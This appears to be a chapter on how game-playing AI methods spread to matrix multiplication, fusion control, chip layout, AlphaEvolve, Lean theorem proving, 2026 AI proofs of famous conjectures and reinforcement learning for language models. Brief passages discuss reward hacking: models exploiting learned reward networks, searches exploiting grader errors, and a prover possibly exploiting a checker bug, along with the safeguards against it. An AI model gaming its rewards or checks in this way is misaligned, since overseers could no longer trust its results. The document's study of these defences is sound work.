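Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}*, started from its solution for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 and cut the number of multiplications from 96 to 95. They also found a new 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices by starting instead from the schoolbook method, which uses 64.

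Their technique, called a flip graph, uses no learning. It takes a correct method and changes it at random in ways that keep it correct. Suppose two moves share the same list u. The first also has v and w, and the second has v′ and w′. Replacing v with v + v′ in the first move and w′ with w′ − w in the second leaves their total effect unchanged. After many such changes, two moves may share two lists. They then merge into one, which saves a multiplication.

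Flip graphs have since produced several further records for 5×5 and 6×6 matrices, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026). In *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, Perminov (2026) combined them with a way of building large methods from small ones and improved the best known results for 207 of 680 sizes.

AlphaTensor was the first to reach 47, and it gave Kauers and Moosbauer their starting point for 5×5. But much of this work turned out not to need a neural network. The simpler approach depends on the same mathematical description of the problem, which researchers had used for decades before DeepMind made it into a game.

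### Holding a plasma in shape

Matrix multiplication can be rewritten as a game without losing anything, because the board is the mathematical problem itself. An AI learning to control a fusion experiment practices in a simulation that can only approximate the real machine.

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold an extremely hot, electrically conducting gas, called a plasma, away from the walls. Engineers usually design several controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and they have to redo much of that work for a new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network. The network read the magnetic sensors of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, and set the voltages of its 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

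This was reinforcement learning, but it did not use AlphaZero's search or self-play. The algorithm, called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, trains two networks. The critic learns to predict how much future reward an action will bring, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Only the actor runs on the tokamak, and it is small because it has to choose each action within 50 millionths of a second. The critic is needed only in training, so it can be larger and have a memory of earlier measurements. Critics without memory did worse, even one with almost five times as many parameters.

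Training took place in a simulator that computes how the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect one another. It does not model how heat and current spread inside the plasma, and uses a few adjustable numbers instead. The researchers varied these numbers at random within ranges taken from real experiments, much as OpenAI did for its robot hand. They also added delays and noise to the simulation, based on measurements of the real equipment.

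The researchers knew the simulator was unreliable in some conditions. They ended a practice run with a large penalty whenever it reached those conditions, so the policy learned to avoid them. TCV's power supplies can also get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changes direction. The researchers discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

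People built the reward from separate goals, such as the plasma's current, its position and the distance of its edge from 32 target points. A formula converts the error in each goal into a quality score between 0 and 1, and another formula combines the scores. One of the formulas they used is the geometric mean. Suppose there are two equally weighted goals, with scores of 0.9 for current and 0.4 for shape:

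√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60

Raising the better score from 0.9 to 1.0 gives √(1.0 × 0.4) = 0.63, while raising the worse one from 0.4 to 0.5 gives √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67. The policy therefore gains more by improving its worst score. With an ordinary average, both improvements would count the same.

Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. The policy then controlled the real plasma without further training. In the first full test, the typical error in the position of the plasma's edge was 0.75 cm, well within the goal of 2 cm. Other policies produced more difficult shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 0.2 seconds planned.

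Each trained policy transferred from the simulator to the real machine. The researchers used the same method for different plasma shapes, but adjusted the reward and trained a new policy for each experiment. A conventional controller still created the plasma and held it for about the first tenth of a second. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses, so a machine that a disruption could damage would need a separate protection system.

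DeepMind later made the method more practical: in a follow-up on TCV, Brendan Tracey and colleagues reported up to 65% better shape accuracy and at least three times faster training for new tasks. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on another tokamak, DIII-D in San Diego, to avoid an instability that can tear the plasma's magnetic structure. They trained their policy in a model learned from past experiments, which is an option when a laboratory has plenty of data but no good simulator. In October 2025 DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a much larger tokamak that the company was still building. They planned to use reinforcement learning to help find ways to run the machine before it had produced any data.

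### Video compression as a contest with oneself

MuZero's use in video compression is closer to the board-game programs because it kept the tree search. A video encoder has to set how much detail to keep in each frame while keeping the whole file below a size limit. Data used on one frame leaves less for later ones, so planning ahead helps.

Videos differ so much that no single score means the same thing for all of them. In 2022 Amol Mandhane and colleagues at DeepMind solved this by having MuZero compete with its own past results on each video, so that each attempt counted as a win or a loss, as in a board game. At the same picture quality, its files were on average 6.28% smaller than those from the standard method for the VP9 format. On part of YouTube's live traffic, DeepMind measured a 4% reduction in size. The encoder served as a perfect simulator because it could compress the same video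 repeatedly and measure the result each time.

### The dispute over chip layouts

Engineers designing a computer chip have to decide where to put its large components, such as blocks of memory. In 2020 Google introduced a reinforcement-learning method for this job, later named AlphaChip, and published it in *Nature* in 2021. A network places the large components one at a time on a grid, and a simpler program fills in the small ones. The reward is given once the layout is complete and combines estimates of total wire length, congestion and crowding. These estimates stand in for the finished chip's speed, power use and size, which take too long to compute for every practice layout. AlphaChip learns with PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five, and does no tree search.

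Google claimed that the method produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in under six hours. It also claimed that a network trained on earlier chip designs did better on a new one, which would be a case of trained-model transfer.

In a 2023 paper at ISPD, a chip-design conference, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method after rebuilding parts that Google had not released in readable form. In their experiments, commercial software and simulated annealing often did better than Google's program. Simulated annealing is a much older technique that makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less often over time. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper did not include enough detail for anyone to verify its claims.

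Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the San Diego team did not run the published method. Their main objections are these:

1. The team did not train the network on other chips first, so it had no earlier experience to draw on.
2. It used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, and half as many graphics processors.
3. It stopped training before the network had finished improving.
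4. Its test chips were not representative of modern ones.

They add that Markov's review relied partly on an unpublished paper and that he did not disclose that he had co-written it. They also point out that Google uses AlphaChip's layouts in its most advanced chips and that other chipmakers have extended the method.

The first objection is serious because it means the San Diego experiments did not test Google's claim about transfer. But Google did not release a pre-trained network until 2024, so outsiders could not easily have run the complete method at the time. The method's use in real chips is good evidence that its layouts are useful, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives given the same time and computing power, which is what the critics dispute. The two sides have not agreed on a test that would settle this.

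### AlphaEvolve: a language model that rewrites programs

In 2025 DeepMind returned to matrix multiplication with a very different system. AlphaTensor's network had to learn a game from scratch. AlphaEvolve instead uses language models that can already write code, in a loop that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe:

1. A person writes an evaluator, a program that gives any candidate solution one or more scores. The person also supplies a working but possibly crude starting program and marks the parts that may change.
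2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to one of the programs.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. If the new program is promising, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database, which keeps a variety of good programs and not just the best one.

This loop is evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, because progress accumulates in the database and the language model does not learn. The researchers tested the system by removing one part at a time. Results got clearly worse when they always gave the model the original program instead of its successors, or when they used only a small language model.

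For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a standard program instead of playing AlphaTensor's game. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the rank-one terms add up to the tensor. The evaluator measured how few multiplications each version achieved and how reliably. Fifteen successive changes introduced several new techniques, such as adding random noise and pulling the numbers towards whole or half values. AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 matrix sizes and found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

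People soon improved on this too. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Kind of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Any |
| Strassen's method used twice | 49 | Any |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers, including ordinary ones |
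| Mathematicians' follow-up, 2025 | 48 | Any in which one can divide by 2 |

AlphaEvolve was scored on the number of multiplications, but a method with fewer multiplications is not necessarily faster. The first version without complex numbers also needed 315 additions and other simple operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 204. The paper's formulas give an estimate of how large a matrix must be before the method needs fewer total operations than the usual refinement of Strassen's. With 315 simple operations, the matrix would need about 10¹⁷ rows, far more than any computer could store. With 204, it would need about a million. If both methods first convert the matrices into a more convenient form, the figure drops to about 4,500, not counting the operations needed for the conversion. People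 did this work of making AlphaEvolve's result practical.

### From mathematics to data centres

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve beyond matrix multiplication, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%.

One of its most valuable results at Google is a formula for assigning jobs to computers. A job wastes capacity if it uses up a machine's processors and leaves most of its memory idle, because no other job can then use the memory. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory, the formula gives the machine a score of

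−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, though Google's scheduler also takes other goals into account. Suppose a job needs half of the free processor capacity on two machines. On the first it also needs half of the free memory, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On the second it needs only a tenth of the memory, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The formula prefers the first machine, where the job uses both resources evenly.

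AlphaEvolve found the formula using a simulator based on records of Google's data centres. In use, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. DeepMind had considered deep reinforcement learning for scheduling, but the formula performed better. Engineers could also read it, predict its effects and fix it if it went wrong, which made it easier to trust than a neural network.

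Another result made an important operation in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to design its TPUs by May 2026. The system had also helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. For electricity grids, it raised the share of problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The delivery company FM Logistic used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient. AlphaEvolve became available to all Google Cloud customers in July, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

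Probably no other system in the AlphaGo tradition has handled as wide a range of practical problems as AlphaEvolve with so little change to its method. Its language model's knowledge of programming and mathematics carries over to each new problem without retraining. People still have to say what counts as a good solution, and that can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and finding scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), engineers who used it to speed up calculations on encrypted data also began with expert instructions, an example program and an evaluator. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested many of the mathematical problems and advised on how to formulate them.

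Novikov and colleagues say that the need for an automatic evaluator rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as how simple a program is. A language model could grade a market report in the same way, but the search might then exploit the model's errors, as the ring attacker exploited KataGo's, and there would be no exact check like the one matrix multiplication provides.

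### AlphaGo's scientific descendants

In March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind's chief executive described all this work as growing out of AlphaGo. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) presents AlphaGo as the breakthrough that led to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and writes that DeepMind has "applied its groundbreaking approach to many other areas of science and mathematics".

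"Approach" can mean several things, and these systems share very different amounts with AlphaGo:

| System | Learns by trial and error for a reward | Uses tree search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero for video | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaProof, which proves theorems | Yes | Yes |
| Tokamak controller | Yes | No |
| AlphaChip | Yes | No |
| AlphaEvolve | No, the language model stays fixed | No, it evolves programs |
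| AlphaFold 2 | No | No |

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and it does combine a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search. AlphaTensor, which he doesn't mention, descends from AlphaGo just as directly. He compares AlphaEvolve with AlphaGo more loosely, since it searches for programs as AlphaGo searched for moves. But people were evolving computer programs long before AlphaGo, and Novikov and colleagues place AlphaEvolve in that older tradition. Hassabis also says that an "AI co-scientist", in which several agents debate hypotheses, draws on AlphaGo's principles of search and reasoning. Its hypotheses and the standards for judging them are written in ordinary language, so it has no equivalent of a Go game's exact score.

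Hassabis's claim is defensible if we read "approach" broadly, as using a neural network to find good candidates among far too many possibilities to check, and a score to choose between them. This describes AlphaEvolve fairly well, but it is little evidence that skill at games carries over, because a system can fit the description without using any method developed for a game.

AlphaFold 2 doesn't fit even the broad description. It was trained mainly to reproduce more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. It had no opponent and collected no reward by trying things out. DeepMind also trained it on some of its own most confident predictions, but those came from a network that had learned from experimental structures. AlphaGo helped AlphaFold in ways that are harder to measure, by leaving DeepMind with the money and confidence to take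 on a 50-year-old problem and with experience in building large neural networks.

In 2017, Silver and Hassabis suggested that AlphaGo Zero's techniques might help with protein folding. They were right that the problem was within reach, but AlphaFold most resembles the part of AlphaGo that AlphaGo Zero had dropped, the network that learned to predict human experts' moves.

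## Mathematics as a game with exact rules: AlphaProof and later provers

Fixed rules of logic determine whether a proof is correct, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. Until recently, mathematicians checked proofs by reading them, and a long proof could take months. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. The leading AI laboratories mostly use one called Lean, in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows.

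### A proof as a series of moves

Lean tracks a proof state, which consists of the available facts and the goals still to prove. The user types a command called a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or produces the next state. The proof below shows that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. In it, ha and hb are labels for the assumptions that a and b are even.

| Tactic | Facts available | Still to prove |
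|---|---|---|
| Start | a is twice some number, b is twice some number | a + b is twice some number |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` | a = 2m, b is twice some number | a + b is twice some number |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` | a = 2m, b = 2n | a + b is twice some number |
| `use m + n` | a = 2m, b = 2n | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| `omega` | a = 2m, b = 2n | Nothing |

When proving a theorem in Lean is treated as a game, the proof state is the position, a tactic is a move, and Lean's acceptance of the finished proof is the win. Lean is also a perfect simulator, because it computes the exact proof state that follows each tactic.

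Only the third move takes thought. Typing `use m` instead would be legal but would leave the goal a + b = 2m, which is false unless b is 0. Lean gives no warning of this, so a player can be in a lost position without knowing it. A player also can't list every possible move, because any expression can follow `use`.

The last tactic, `omega`, is a procedure that people wrote to automate simple arithmetic with whole numbers. Lean's users have written many such tools, and hundreds of volunteers have built Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems. Anyone who trains an AI system in Lean builds on an environment that already contains years of work by other people.

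A system that learns to prove theorems in Lean needs a supply of problems, including some that are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough for it to solve, because Lean doesn't provide an opponent of matching strength the way self-play does.

### How AlphaProof learned

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe DeepMind's answer, AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Several of them, including David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser, had worked on AlphaZero or MuZero.

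AlphaProof began with training on existing text, code and proofs rather than with random play. A random game of Go still ends with a winner, but random tactics almost never finish a proof, so a system that started with them would have almost no successes to learn from. DeepMind first trained a network of three billion parameters to predict text and computer code, using about 300 billion text fragments. The network then learned to imitate people from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic that someone had used next. AlphaGo Zero had dropped this kind of human data.

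AlphaProof also needed problems to practice on. People had written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate them. It turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. On a test set of Olympiad problems, its first translation was correct about 60% of the time. That is good enough for practice, because a wrong translation is usually still a valid exercise. For example, if the translator leaves out the condition that n is positive, the statement may be false when n is 0, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. The system therefore tried both to prove and to disprove each statement.

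AlphaProof searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searched for moves, with two main changes. First, the network proposed only a sample of moves, as in AlphaTensor, but the search drew more samples at states it visited often. Second, the search had to handle tactics that split a goal into parts. Proving "P and Q", for example, requires proving both P and Q. While a Go player needs only one good move in each position, a prover has to finish every part, so the search concentrated on the part that looked hardest.

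Every tactic earned a reward of −1, which favoured short proofs. When a goal was split into parts, the value of the state depended only on the part that needed the most tactics. For example, if one part needed 3 more tactics and the other needed 7, the value was −7 rather than −10.

Whenever the search found a proof or disproof that Lean accepted, the network trained on the tactics that had worked and on how many steps had remained at each point. This main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for 20 days.

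For the hardest problems, DeepMind added another stage, test-time reinforcement learning. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then ran its usual training loop on these variants while repeatedly returning to the original problem. The resulting network is adapted to a single problem, which is close to the opposite of a broad ability.

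### Silver after three days

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's problems. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for silver and one point short of gold.

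Contestants have nine hours, split over two sessions, to solve all six problems. AlphaProof's score was comparable to a silver medallist's, but it needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved.

People translated the problems into Lean by hand. A 40% error rate in translation does little harm during training, but a perfect proof of a mistranslated problem would have scored nothing. Some problems also ask for an answer, such as all the numbers with a certain property, and the Lean statement must include that answer before anyone can prove the statement. A Gemini model, rather than a person, proposed many candidate answers, and AlphaProof eliminated most of them by proving them wrong.

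### Gold without Lean

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode worked without the translation, reading the 2025 problems in English and writing its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model. Neither model solved the sixth problem.

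These solutions contained no Lean, so human markers had to read them. DeepMind trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions, and included general hints about Olympiad problems in its instructions. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers, and Hassabis describes it as "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". It resembles AlphaGo less closely than AlphaProof does, because no simulator checks whether a step in prose is valid.

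General models soon became good at Lean as well. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system that connects an ordinary coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to Lean and a few search tools. The system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates, without any training for the purpose. The underlying model had probably seen plenty of Lean code in its general training. Still, DeepMind had to train a special network for this kind of work in 2024, and less than two years later others could use a general model without further training. Some developers continued to train special models. Seed-Prover 1.5, for instance, learned through large-scale reinforcement learning in which it repeatedly used Lean.

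*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026. The agents took 11 days to do what mathematicians had expected to take years. Their proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, chose the target, and he and collaborators at Columbia University had built the platform that tracked which parts depended on which. Andrew Wiles had already found a proof in the 1990s, so the agents had to translate a known argument and fill in its gaps, not discover one.

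### The Unique Games Conjecture

Weeks later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new results from an unreleased model that it had begun training on 28 August. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that Lean accepts.

Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. One form of it concerns puzzles made of equations such as x − y = 3, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock with k hours. If all the equations can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each value for x, because the equations then determine the rest. If some equations must fail, the conjecture is that, for a large enough clock, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the equations can hold from those in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a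 fast general method. The same is conjectured however close the two figures are to 100% and 0%.

The theorem settles how well computers can approximate many practical problems. One is dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. Because the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

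OpenAI's staff evidently did little to direct most of this work. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The staff did more on publication, and an outside group of mathematicians advised the company on how to release the results.

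Not every result in the release has a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, relays a warning that some of the results without one "could have issues". It also lists a paper on matrix multiplication, the subject AlphaTensor worked on, that reduces the number of operations for n×n matrices to roughly n²·²⁵, compared with about n²·⁸¹ for Strassen's method. This result applies to matrices of all sizes, whereas AlphaTensor could only play its game on one small size at a time.

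### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges when s is a complex number with real part above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes up to one million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for x = 1,000,000 is below √x · log x / (8π), or about 550, and that a similar limit applies to all larger numbers.

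On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between OpenAI's single prompts and Alpöge's months of expert guidance. Alpöge combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a setting where the combination might also work for the primes. Claude then took over much of the technical argument, some of it in areas Alpöge had not mastered, and he released the proof before he fully understood it.

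A person could not read 17 million lines in any reasonable time, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
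3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

The volunteers ran the last check on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, in case the original files contained malicious code. Such precautions matter more as provers get stronger. A system built to get proofs accepted could, in principle, find a bug in the checker, just as the boat in CoastRunners found a lagoon full of targets. This is why people use several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug.

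### The invariant subspace problem

The first check can depend on a single word, as in the invariant subspace problem. Rotating ordinary space leaves the axis of rotation in place. The problem asks whether something similar must happen in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space. An operator moves the points of this space in a way that respects addition and scaling, and it is bounded if it never stretches any length by more than some fixed factor. Must every bounded operator map some closed subspace into itself, other than the single point zero and the whole space? A subspace is closed if it contains every point that its own points can get arbitrarily close to.

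On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. The proof gives an operator that leaves no such subspace in place. An internal Claude model found the argument, and the company's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation.

Without the word "closed", the answer would be an easy yes. For any nonzero point x, the finite combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that T maps into itself, and this subspace is always smaller than the whole space. A formal statement that left out "closed" would therefore be a different problem with the opposite answer. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) deleted the condition from the formal statement as a test, and Lean correctly rejected the proof. With the condition in place, three separate checkers accepted it. The Lean files total only 3,753 lines,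 and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published an explanation of the construction for human readers.

### What came from games

AlphaProof is a strong case of method transfer. DeepMind applied AlphaZero's loop of search and learning to mathematics, and the changes this required are documented. No trained model carried over from Go or chess. The loop also depended on things that board games don't require, above all a library of human proofs to imitate and a network already trained on a large amount of human writing.

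It is harder to tell what the models behind the 2026 results inherited from game-playing AI. OpenAI's announcement gives the amount of computation used for an average result but not the training algorithm. Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, without specifying which. Since many of OpenAI's results have no Lean version, its model evidently did not need Lean to check every step while it searched for a proof, as AlphaProof did. For such results, Lean's role is more to check a finished proof than to provide the environment for finding one.

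The exact check carried over from games to mathematics, and it has become more valuable. Observers could see that AlphaGo had won before they understood its moves. In the same way, if a prover produced a formally checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could rely on the result even if few, if any, of them could explain why it is true.

Lean's acceptance of a proof is a poor measure of how well the proof is explained. The organisers of a new Lean leaderboard say that they accept any correct proof and do not try to measure whether people could read or reuse it. Length is also a poor measure of clarity. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. They also released an edition meant to be readable, which is four times as long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*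 (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide in classical language, written with the help of three AI systems. It still rests on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

Lean can only partly test new concepts. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found much of OpenAI's paper unclear but said it introduces a completely new construction. Lean tests such a construction indirectly, because one that doesn't work won't lead to a proof, but it can't test whether the idea will be useful elsewhere.

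The proof checker doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking, and would accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People posed all three of the famous problems, the most recent of them 24 years before it was solved. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem* had stated one of them in Lean while it was still open. Designers could reward a theorem for how many later proofs use it, but a system could raise that score by splitting one theorem into a hundred small ones that depend on each other.

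AI systems have begun to show some judgement about which results are worth publishing. In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but found a new result, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist examine it. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with choosing the problem and guiding the investigation. Recognising a publishable by-product is a real but modest step beyond proving a given statement, since the result's connection to a famous problem made its interest fairly obvious.

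Hassabis sets a much higher bar for original invention. He argues that a new strategy in Go is not enough, and that a truly creative system would have to invent a game as deep and as worthy of study as Go. Khot's conjecture is a fair mathematical equivalent of such a game. Its importance became clear only over many years, as others worked out its consequences. A training system that had to wait that long for each reward would learn very little.

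## Language models trained on checkable tasks and tested on open-ended work

Lean checks every step of a proof, but few people write their questions in Lean. A maths exercise with a numerical answer or a programming exercise with test cases is easier to check, because a program only has to test the result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks to train language models. The model writes several answers to a question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Since 2025 this has been a standard stage in building the leading models. Developers hope that a model that practises on maths and code will also get better at work that is harder to check, such as the market report on electric bicycles.

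### Eight answers to one question

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of the PPO algorithm that trained OpenAI Five. PPO normally trains an extra network to predict the reward. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead, so it doesn't need that network.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. The correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each answer's advantage is

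A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every text fragment in the two correct answers more likely and every fragment in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
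| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one or two of the model's eight answers to a question are right, training strongly reinforces them. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so someone has to find questions that it can solve some of the time.

Two other terms keep the model from changing too fast. One stops rewarding an update once it has changed an answer's probability by more than a set factor. The other penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. If an answer has become twice as likely as under the reference copy, the penalty is 0.5 − log 0.5 − 1 = 0.193.

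### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a model trained to reason in this general way but published few details. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a full training method four months later.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text, and skipped the usual step of imitating worked solutions. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts:

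- **Accuracy.** For maths, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the model's program on test cases.
- **Format.** The model had to put its reasoning between two markers and its answer between two others.

DeepSeek did not reward the model for how it reasoned. The penalty for diverging from the reference copy was also weak, because DeepSeek multiplied it by 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

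On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The answers also got much longer, as the model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. Nobody had asked for these changes, but answers that contained such checks were presumably right more often.

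R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek's remedy, the finished R1, took four stages, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also lays out:

1. The model imitated thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It practised on checkable questions again, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered its scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the text easier to read.
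3. DeepSeek had the model write many candidate answers, kept the best, mixed them with other kinds of data such as writing, and trained the model to imitate about 800,000 examples in all.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests. For general requests, the reward came from neural networks trained to predict which answers are helpful or safe.

DeepMind removed human examples between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek started without worked examples but had to add them to make a product people would want to use.

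DeepSeek avoided learned reward networks for maths and code because it had found that models learn to exploit them, raising their scores without improving their work. This is usually called reward hacking. In the last stage, DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on such rewards could lead to the same problem.

### What AlphaGo got from its search

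In 2026 the robotics researcher Eric Jang rebuilt AlphaGo with a few thousand dollars of rented computing power. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, he explains why AlphaGo's training was so much more efficient than the same kind of training for language models.

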